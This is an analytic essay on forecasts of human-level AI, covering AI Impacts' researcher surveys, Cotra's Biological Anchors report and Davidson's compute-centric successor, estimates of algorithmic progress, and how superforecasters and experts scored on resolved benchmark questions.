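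The newest survey results appeared in September 2026, but the answers are from December 2024, so they predate every model released in 2025 and 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, after removing people they had invited by mistake.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated | Gap in years |
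|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Some publications give the 2022 survey's figure as 2060. In their preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain that small changes to their code and data cleaning moved the original figure by a year.

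The forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved twelve or thirteen years earlier in just over a year. The addition of new respondents doesn't explain the change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, peer-reviewed version) reports that respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions closely matching those of the full sample. The 2023 survey took place in October, eleven months after ChatGPT launched.

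Baobao Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors from the same two conferences for a separate survey in 2019, and 524 took part. Their combined forecast for human-level machine intelligence was 2060. The team also resurveyed some people who had answered in 2016, and their forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the shift, but its answers give no sign that these researchers foresaw the language-model boom.

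*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had already reported a similarly early median for HLMI, 2040 to 2050, with a 90% chance by 2075, from a poll run in 2012 and 2013. Its definition of HLMI set a lower bar, so by 2024 researchers had returned to about the same date for a much harder target.

### From three answers to one date

Nobody in the survey draws a probability curve. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, say how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person therefore supplies three points, and AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to them, a curve that starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%:

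F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

Here t is the number of years since the survey, k sets the curve's shape, θ stretches it in time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes it level off at 100%. The fit picks the k and θ that give the smallest squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities. Averaging the n personal curves year by year gives the combined forecast

P(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

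and the headline date is the year in which P reaches 50%.

The year when the average probability reaches 50% can differ a lot from the middle respondent's date. Suppose four in ten researchers give HLMI a 95% chance of arriving by 2047 and the other six give it a 20% chance. The average is 50%, so the headline date would be 2047, although most of the group thinks HLMI is unlikely by then.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tested how much the choice of curve and the method of combining answers affect the 2023 results. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often misses one of the three points each respondent gave. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Curves flexible enough to pass through all three points changed the combined dates only slightly. Replacing the average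 with the median had a larger effect, but Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is an improvement.

The wording of the question affects the forecast more than the curve-fitting does. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned people to name either years or probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, 17 years away, and the second group's implied 2057, 34 years away, though both groups answered in the same month. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, and the published date of 2047 is a compromise between them.

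### Every task by 2042, every job by 2098

Asking about jobs instead of tasks makes an even larger difference. Most respondents estimate when HLMI, which concerns tasks, will arrive. Some instead estimate when "full automation of labor" will arrive, meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In December 2024, the estimates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation of labor.

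The dates for HLMI and for the automation of all jobs are far apart and in the wrong order. Jobs consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job too. The chance that all jobs can be automated by a given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of HLMI by then. Respondents in all four surveys put it far lower, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why.

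Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, but this difference cannot explain much of the gap. In Adamczewski's version of the 2023 curves, HLMI reaches a 50% probability in 2047, while the automation of all jobs has reached only 20% by 2051. For disruption alone to explain that, researchers would have to expect disruption within 28 years to hold AI back in at least 60% of the cases where HLMI would otherwise have arrived.

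Some respondents may have misread the jobs question as asking when employers will actually replace their workers, although the survey tells them to consider only whether it would be feasible. In a review of forecasting methods, Sarma and colleagues describe this forecast as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If they can read it that way, some of the respondents probably did too.

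The preceding questions may also affect the answers. People in the jobs group first estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last, and only afterwards give a date for all occupations. They have therefore just thought about the hardest case, whereas someone who reads "every task" may picture a typical one. In 2023 the most common choice for a last occupation was a computing or mathematical job, so many respondents apparently expected work like their own to be among the last automated. This explanation seems the most convincing, and AI Impacts could test it by giving the HLMI group the same warm-up questions.

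The 2023 survey produced a third estimate by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 years, or 2042, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for the automation of all jobs. This gives some support to the earlier HLMI date, though many of these areas are narrow, and the calculation assumes that the remaining distance is no harder than the distance already covered.

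Press reports mostly quote the HLMI date, which Adamczewski found has circulated far more widely than the date for jobs. He proposes combining the two questions. With his other changes, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. That is a fairer summary of what researchers said in 2023, but pooling two answers that contradict each other doesn't show which is closer to the truth. The gap between the two dates is large enough to change policy. A government that relied on the 2024 date for tasks would have had 18 years from the survey to negotiate and ratify a treaty, compared with 74 years if it had relied on the date for jobs.

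### Scoring the milestone tasks

The 2023 survey also asked about 39 specific tasks and received around 250 estimates for each. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it within a year, whether or not it chooses to. Nobody can observe that directly, so the table below uses the first public system that roughly met the description. The 2016 forecasts come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on that year's survey.

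| Task | Survey | 50% forecast | Achieved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | 2016 | About 2024 | 2021 | Forecast too late |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | 2023 | Forecast too late |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | About 2023, disputed for less common languages | About right |
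| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | About 2022 | Not by 2022 | Forecast too early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2023 | By 2033 | 2025, disputed | Probably too late |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2023 | 2042 | Disputed | Open |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2023 | 2040 | No known case | Open |
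| Solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Claimed in 2026 | Open |

A demonstration shows that a task was feasible by that date, so it is fairly safe to call a forecast "too late" if the task was demonstrated before the predicted date. Calling a forecast "too early" is less certain, because a task can be feasible before anyone demonstrates it. Perhaps a rich laboratory could have built a laundry robot by 2022 but chose to spend the money on other things.

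Several of the other verdicts depend on how strictly one reads the task. In 2023, GPT-4 earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement US History exam, which includes essays. But the survey also required the essay to get past plagiarism detectors, and a strict judge might include newer software that looks for AI writing. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an annual math contest for undergraduates in which the best human score that year was 90. The result was self-reported, and the problems had been public for almost a year.

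The machine-learning paper is even harder to judge. In 2025 a paper generated by a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI scored high enough in peer review to enter a workshop at a major conference. But workshops accept weaker papers than the conferences they belong to, and a "high-quality" paper presumably has to meet a higher standard.

Researchers' forecasts were too late for tasks that consist of text or code and too early for the one task that requires physical manipulation. Language models account for all four AI successes in the table, so these should count as only one or two independent tests.

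Because HLMI covers every task, its date depends on the last task to be automated, which may well be manual. AGI concerns cognitive work, so it doesn't require robots that can wire a house. AGI could therefore arrive well before 2042 even if researchers are right about that date for HLMI.

Comparing one survey with the next is a poor substitute for scoring forecasts against outcomes. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. Some of this shift, which makes the original respondents look too optimistic, is a product of the method. The newer surveys kept every old task, including any that AI could already do. The October 2023 list still contained simple Python code and the history essay, months after the release of GPT-4. Each fitted curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, so its 50% point is always in the future, even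 if AI can already do the task.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast dates for 32 repeated tasks moved earlier by only 1.0 year on average, while the date for HLMI moved earlier by 13 years and the date for the automation of all jobs by 48. If researchers had learned mainly that particular abilities were closer, the nearer dates should have moved more. The large shifts in the distant dates may reflect a general change of mood after ChatGPT. A more generous reading is that researchers shortened their estimates of each wait by a similar proportion. The expected wait for HLMI fell from about 37 years to 24, a cut of roughly a third, and a similar cut would remove only a year or two from a task expected in five years.

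The 2023 survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, which is the earliest date at which its HLMI forecast can be tested. If HLMI has not arrived by then, the forecast's Brier score will be 0.01, barely worse than the score of 0 for a sceptic who had ruled it out.

### The mathematics forecasts

AI researchers expected mathematics to be among the last abilities AI would master. Grace and colleagues report that researchers in 2023 expected AI to take 22 years, until 2045, to prove theorems that top journals would publish today. They expected it to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. That was the longest estimate for any of the 39 tasks, ten years longer than for wiring a house.

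These answers are hard to reconcile with the HLMI date from the same survey. If machines will do every task better than people by 2047, they must do mathematical research better than mathematicians by then. Yet a typical famous problem would remain unsolved for another three years. The mismatch suggests that many people gave a date for "every task" without thinking through the hardest ones. It isn't strictly a contradiction, because people have failed to solve those problems too, and different respondents answered the two questions.

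In September 2026 OpenAI made a claim about the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem concerning the equations of fluid motion. If mathematicians accept a solution from 2026, the forecast of 2050 will have been 24 years too late, the largest error in the table.

It is too early to score it that way. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so no result from 2026 could win the money before 2028. Specialists may reach a view much sooner. If the proof is in a form that a computer can check, software can confirm that each step follows, and people then need to confirm that the formal statement matches the Navier–Stokes problem. Until independent mathematicians have done so, the right entry is "claimed".

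An accepted proof would make the survey's forecast a bad miss, but would not refute it outright. A wide probability distribution with a median of 2050 might still give a few per cent to a solution by 2026, though a forecaster who had said 20% would have given several times as much probability to what happened.

### Objections and replies

Nine out of ten people invited to the 2024 survey did not answer. In the 2023 survey, 85% did not answer, and a commenter on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* made the usual objection that researchers who don't worry about AI may have ignored the email and might have answered differently.

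Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a 15% response rate is ordinary for a mailing of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and another recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of the people who answered anything, 95% reached the end, so the questions about catastrophe did not drive many away. Grace also found that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment as respondents overall, 5%.

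This is a good defence of the risk figures, which attract most of the criticism. It is a weaker defence of the dates, since someone can expect AI soon without worrying about it. The most useful check on the dates is to compare respondents by where they studied. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and they expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others. Restoring their full share would bring the combined date forward by less than two years, because it would raise their share of the responses by less than 16 percentage points. Known differences of this kind therefore have a small effect compared with question wording. There may also be unknown differences, and Grace suggests looking for them by paying some people far more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ.

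In the 2024 edition, the organisers discarded 472 of the 2,052 replies, almost a quarter, because those people should not have been invited. If the earlier invitation lists contained similar mistakes that nobody removed, part of the forecast's move from 2047 to 2042 could come from a change in whose replies were counted.

The organisers also concede, according to Portfolio, that their sample probably contains too few people from the companies building the most advanced models. These companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its mailing list. Including more of their staff would probably make the dates earlier, because they see new systems months before outsiders and the heads of the leading laboratories expect much faster progress than the typical expert. The dates would barely move in a representative poll of the profession, since these employees are a small part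 of a field with tens of thousands of authors. Giving their answers more weight might improve the survey as a forecast if their inside knowledge outweighs their financial interest in the subject, but this can't be tested until questions about AGI are resolved.

More recent polls are no better as replacements. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online survey of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years, although 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. With so few respondents, the margin of error on the first figure would be about eight percentage points even for a random sample. Still, the results are consistent with a large shift in opinion since December 2024.

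The most serious objection is that AI researchers have no training in forecasting, and Grace and colleagues largely accept it. They write that experts in many fields forecast poorly, that their own respondents disagree too widely for most of them to be nearly right, and that large framing effects are a reason to doubt even the combined answers. But they note that the average of many noisy guesses can be accurate even when the individual guesses are not. Grace adds that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of the decision-makers.

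Averaging survey answers only removes errors that point in different directions. Asking for probabilities instead of years makes a whole group give later dates, and asking about jobs instead of tasks makes the dates much later still. A survey of 20,000 people would measure those shifted answers more precisely without correcting them. The surveys are therefore much better evidence of how researchers' opinions have changed than of when HLMI will arrive. AI Impacts has kept nearly all of its questions the same since 2016, so any bias from the wording should be similar each time, and the forecast's move from 2059 to 2042 in two and a half years probably reflects a real change of opinion.

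## Why does the best-known compute-based forecast now look too late?

Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, so some forecasters instead calculate a date from trends in computing power. The best-known example is Biological Anchors, or Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Bio Anchors estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, then works out when a developer could afford that much. Its median date was in the early 2050s. Many forecasters now expect AGI one or two decades sooner, and later data suggest that Cotra greatly underestimated how fast training algorithms improve, which was one of her inputs.

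### From a brain to a date

*AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) explains that Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a system with a brain's abilities, whereas Moravec had compared the speed of computers with the brain's. Computation is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

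Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, puts the brain's capacity at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumes that transformative AI would need about ten times as much, given how sophisticated network designs seemed in 2020. She then estimates the network's size from the usual ratio of computation to size in existing networks. This gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which is slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. Larger networks need more training data, so the total is

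Training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

Here F is the computation per second of experience, about 10¹⁶ FLOP, and P is the number of parameters. KP^α is the number of lessons a network of that size needs, with K and α estimated from existing networks. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of seconds of experience in each lesson, or roughly how long the system must act before it gets feedback on whether it did well. H is a property of training, unlike METR's time horizon, which is measured on finished models.

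Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. A program that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, so its horizon is about a second. Other abilities might need horizons of several years, because natural selection may have shaped them over whole human generations. Her median estimate of the compute required ranges from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on H. A year has about 32 million seconds, so if a one-second horizon requires 10³¹ FLOP, a one-year horizon requires about 3 × 10³⁸, which roughly accounts for the width of the range.

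The report has short-, medium- and long-horizon versions of this estimate, plus three other anchors. One assumes the system needs about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Another uses all the computation animal brains performed during evolution. The lowest uses the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for thirty years performs about 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI used about thirty times that to train GPT-4, which was not AGI. Cotra had already reduced the weight on such low figures. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by the research group Epoch AI, says she spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all far too low.

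The other half of the calculation is how much computation a developer can buy. Spending on the largest training runs grows, and the price of each operation falls. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given result, so a FLOP in 2030 should go further than a FLOP in 2020. Multiplying the three gives effective compute:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

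The forecast sets the efficiency of 2020's algorithms to 1. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the probability that it requires no more effective compute than a developer can afford by then. For instance, suppose the distribution puts a 30% chance on a requirement of 10³³ FLOP or less. If a developer can afford 10³³ effective FLOP in 2040, the chance by 2040 is 30%.

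The report estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Other accounts round the median to 2050 or give it as 2053.

Two years later, Cotra moved her own median to 2040, with a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050 (*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, 2022). Her main reasons were that a less capable system could be transformative, that training with short horizons might be enough, and that the field had progressed surprisingly fast. The first two reduce the computation that transformative AI requires. A separate problem, how quickly developers could supply that computation, later attracted the most attention.

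### The check on the inputs

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, compares the report's inputs with later data. Its figures come from John Crox's 2025 report card on a successor to Cotra's model, and Crox relied on Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025.

Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices, so she more or less foresaw the enormous data centres of the past few years. She left out the growing length of training runs, which was a smaller factor. Her large error was on algorithms. Her model assumed that they become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch estimated about 200%, which means the same computation goes three times as far each year. In Epoch's data, physical computing power for training also grew 3.6-fold a year. Together these make effective compute grow about 10.7-fold a year. The model had effective compute growing only 3.6-fold a year,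 the same rate Epoch measured for physical computing power alone.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that AGI needs twelve orders of magnitude (a trillion times) more effective compute than the training runs of 2020. If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, the wait is

years = 12 / log₁₀(g)

which is 21.6 years at 3.6-fold growth and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold. Counting from 2020, AGI moves from about 2042 to about 2032. Correcting only the algorithms, from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year, brings the wait down to 13.1 years, so that one input accounts for about eight and a half of the ten years.

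This illustrates how sensitive the model is to growth rates, but the full model uses a wide range of requirements instead of a single target. Compute growth also slows in such models once spending on training can no longer grow faster than the economy, which helps explain why the report's median was 2052 rather than 2042.

Cotra had warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other main component. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012. By 2019 the computation needed had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, which is equivalent to efficiency growing 68% a year.

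She then chose a slower rate of 30% a year, which corresponds to a halving about every 32 months. She reasoned that researchers had been able to work directly on recognising images, but could not practise on a transformative model that did not exist yet, and that such a model might need progress on several separate problems. At the paper's rate, the wait in the example would have been 18 years instead of 21.6, so her adjustment explains only part of the error.

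The rest comes from relying on AlexNet. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements for it, while many remained to be found for the most advanced language models.

If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, it rose about 1.5 million-fold between 2020 and 2026, compared with about 2,200-fold in the model. At the model's pace, developers would not have reached the actual 2026 level until about 2031, the year by which Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance. Her estimates of how much compute AGI requires are therefore compatible with the absence of AGI in 2026. The data show that she underestimated how fast effective compute would grow, but they are little evidence of how much AGI requires, and the new date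 depends equally on both.

### Davidson's model and the date of 2030

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a successor, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, in June 2023. It keeps Cotra's distribution of requirements but changes how effective compute grows. Cotra had assumed that hardware and algorithms improve at steady rates, whereas in Davidson's model their improvement depends on how much research people pay for and how much of that research AI does.

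Davidson mainly asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that training AGI would take 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of the tasks. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, that takes eight years. Modelling human investment and its bottlenecks in more detail lengthens this to about twelve. Letting AI take over part of the research shortens it to about five, because each improvement helps to produce the next. When Davidson ran the model many times with different inputs, the median was about three years, with a tenth of runs under ten months and a tenth over twelve years.

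In a forum post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guessed that AI would probably speed up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 by the time it could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, and that the effect would keep growing.

Davidson's model gives a median date of 2043 for AGI, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gives for Bio Anchors. Both use the same training requirements, so the whole difference comes from three changes. Davidson's model includes automated research, allows higher maximum spending on a training run, and includes the possibility that developers could automate all tasks sooner by using enormous amounts of computation to run AI systems. It leaves out data shortages and the delay between developing a system and using it, both of which could make the real date later.

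Crox's report card on this model is very probably the post *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), although its growth rates differ from those on Astral Codex Ten. *Takeoff speeds update* puts the annual growth of effective compute at about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model and 12-fold in Epoch's data. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude would take about 30 years at the first rate and 11 at the second. The two posts nearly agree on how fast effective compute actually grew, but disagree more on the rate the model had assumed.

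The post starts from 2040, its date for full economic automation under the model's original settings, and makes two changes:

| Settings | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The headline date of about 2030 is an average of three scenarios, in which full automation arrives in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035. Astral Codex Ten attributes the 2030 date to Epoch's numbers, but those numbers alone move the forecast only to late 2034. Reaching 2030 also depends on cutting the training requirement 5,000-fold, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

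That cut is based on a guess that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 1% of them, so a system that already automates 2.5% needs a little over five more. Adding these to the estimated effective compute of the 2024 systems gives the new requirement. The evidence for 2.5% includes interviews with AI researchers and a METR test in which models scored as well as human researchers who had about four hours. *Takeoff speeds update* says that such estimates are hard to ground in data, and that the date would change substantially if the true figure were 0.25% or 15%.

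The recalculated date is itself a forecast, so it cannot confirm that 2043 was wrong. The data support the corrected growth rates well, but the lower compute requirement depends on one person's reading of what AI could do in 2024. The most aggressive of the three scenarios, in which AI can do every task by the end of 2026, looks certain to fail.

### The critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole method was flawed. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he distrusted the anchors and expected some new paradigm to make such calculations irrelevant, much as the aeroplane changed what was possible between 1900 and 1920. He also argued that AGI would come before the 2050s, because if existing methods were going to take that long, researchers would look for better ones and probably find them sooner.

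No such paradigm has clearly appeared. Most progress since 2020 has come from more computation and gradual improvements, as Cotra assumed. The nearest candidates are the reasoning models of 2024, which use far more computation while answering. Astral Codex Ten considers them too small a change to count. A judge more sympathetic to Yudkowsky might disagree, since Bio Anchors counts only training computation. Yudkowsky's expectation of an earlier date looks good only by comparison with other forecasts, and events have not confirmed the reason he stressed most.

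His distrust of the anchors is harder to dismiss. Astral Codex Ten replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. But the average could still be wrong even if it is stable. The seven orders of magnitude between Cotra's shortest and longest horizons would take 12.6 years to cross at the model's growth rate and 6.8 years at the measured one.

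The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the forecast was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue, because computers that keep getting cheaper will eventually be powerful enough for almost any method. So far, cheaper hardware has mattered less than this implies. Epoch estimates that computation per dollar improves by at least 35% a year. At that rate, it accounts for only about an eighth of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. The objection is stronger against a date in the 2050s than one in the 2030s, because spending cannot grow several-fold a year for decades, and once that growth slows, the forecast relies much more on cheaper chips.

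Nostalgebraist also noted in passing that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image recognition, and that she had spent little time on it. This weakness turned out to be much more important than the critique's main argument.

Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who had two more years of data than Cotra, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also thought her model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for the fall in computing prices and for algorithmic efficiency. In the twelve-order example, fixing yearly improvement at 1.3-fold gives a date of about 2042. A forecaster who thought 1.3-fold and 3-fold improvement were equally likely would have put even odds on about 2042 and about 2033.

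Hobbhahn's criticism is the most useful because following it would have improved the forecast even if no one knew the right growth rate. Cotra let readers change the inputs and discussed which mattered most, but the report still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

The estimate that replaced Cotra's 30% is also disputed, though several figures are close together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, quotes Epoch's finding that the training computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. It also quotes Dario Amodei's guess of about 4-fold and an estimate of about 3-fold by Gundlach and colleagues.

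These figures support one another less than they seem to. Gundlach and colleagues started from the falling price of using models and removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Their figure is therefore about running models, while Epoch's is about training them, and efficiency in training and in running models could easily improve at different speeds.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many tests on a common scale by estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each test. Its results appear consistent with earlier estimates of algorithmic progress. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* combines several methods to estimate gains of about 4-fold a year, with substantial uncertainty, partly because gains in mathematics and coding seem to exceed 10-fold and it is unclear how much weight they should get in a general figure.

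The forum post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives the highest estimate. Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to match an earlier model's performance. One commenter objected that the result depends mostly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms. If a company uses ten times the computation it needed, and a year later another company matches the result with a thirtieth of that amount, better algorithms account for only a factor of three.

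The 60-fold figure also gives an implausible result in a model like Cotra's. Combined with 3.6-fold growth in physical computing power, it would cross twelve orders of magnitude in about five years, so AGI should have arrived in 2025. Either AGI needs far more than twelve orders of magnitude or, more likely given the commenter's explanation, catch-up progress is the wrong rate to use here. By contrast, choosing between 3-fold and 4-fold changes the wait by little more than a year.

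Some critics think even 3-fold is too high. They argue that Epoch's method does not distinguish between making existing models cheaper to run and making new, larger ones better. *Takeoff speeds update* therefore uses 1.5-fold in its most cautious scenario, which would make the wait in the example about 16 years.

Algorithmic progress may not have a single yearly rate. Effective compute treats better algorithms as a multiplier that applies equally to models of every size, but the benefit of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, depends on size. The transformer beats older designs at large scale and does worse than them at small scale, so measurements on small models would miss most of its benefit. Other improvements, such as carefully tuned training settings, may help one family of models but not the next, so counting them would make progress look faster than it is.

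## How did superforecasters and experts score on questions that have resolved?

It took about five years of data to show that Cotra's model had the wrong growth rate for algorithms. Tournament forecasts can be checked sooner because they are about narrow events with fixed dates, such as the best score on a mathematics test by next June. In the several sets of questions that have resolved so far, forecasters mostly underestimated how fast mathematics scores and AI companies' revenue would rise, and superforecasters were usually further off than AI experts. Forecasters also overestimated some things, and accuracy on short-term questions has so far had no clear link to a forecaster's long-term views.

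### The 2021 benchmark forecasts

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

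| Test | Content | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges that should contain the true value nine times in ten. If four such intervals are accurate and independent, two or more will miss only about 5% of the time. The MATH and MMLU results are not independent, so the evidence against the forecasters is somewhat weaker.

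The MATH miss also depended on a single day. Google published its language model Minerva on the day the forecasts resolved, which raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%. If Google had waited until July, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the forecasts for later years were too low. The forecasters expected 21% by June 2023, when the best score was 69.6%. They expected 52% by June 2025, but Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) had already resolved at 94.8% on the first day of that year.

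Steinhardt considered whether he had hired poor forecasters. Prizes averaged only about $20 per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who published his own predictions for the contest, thought 50.3% would very probably have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, with no limit on how wide the forecast could be. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the score would exceed 50.3%, even though it was forecasting four years further ahead.

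In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following June, and this time the results fell well within his expected range. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he ranks the Metaculus crowd and himself first, followed by AI experts, superforecasters and Hypermind, in that order. The ranking is only partly based on results. The experts and superforecasters came from a tournament that asked only about 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt compared their answers with newer Metaculus forecasts.

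Hypermind came last mainly because of MMLU, where its median forecast was 72.5% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. One participant in the contest wrote that they skipped this question because they knew GPT-4's score months before the public did. The others could not have learned that score through general forecasting skill.

Sarma and colleagues cite Steinhardt's experiment in their review as showing that AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. That describes the first year better than the second. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a median forecast of 76.3% for June 2023, nearly seven points above the result, which fell just below the crowd's lower quartile.

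The Metaculus median was too high under the contest's official rules but would have been too low under looser ones. The team that reached 69.6% also had a method that scored about ten points higher, but Steinhardt could not count it because its training data broke the rules. Within weeks, GPT-4 reached 84.3% using a tool that runs code. Readers argued over whether that should count, because the human contests behind MATH forbid calculators.

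### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of superforecasters against experts began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Until October, they forecast threats such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

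| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

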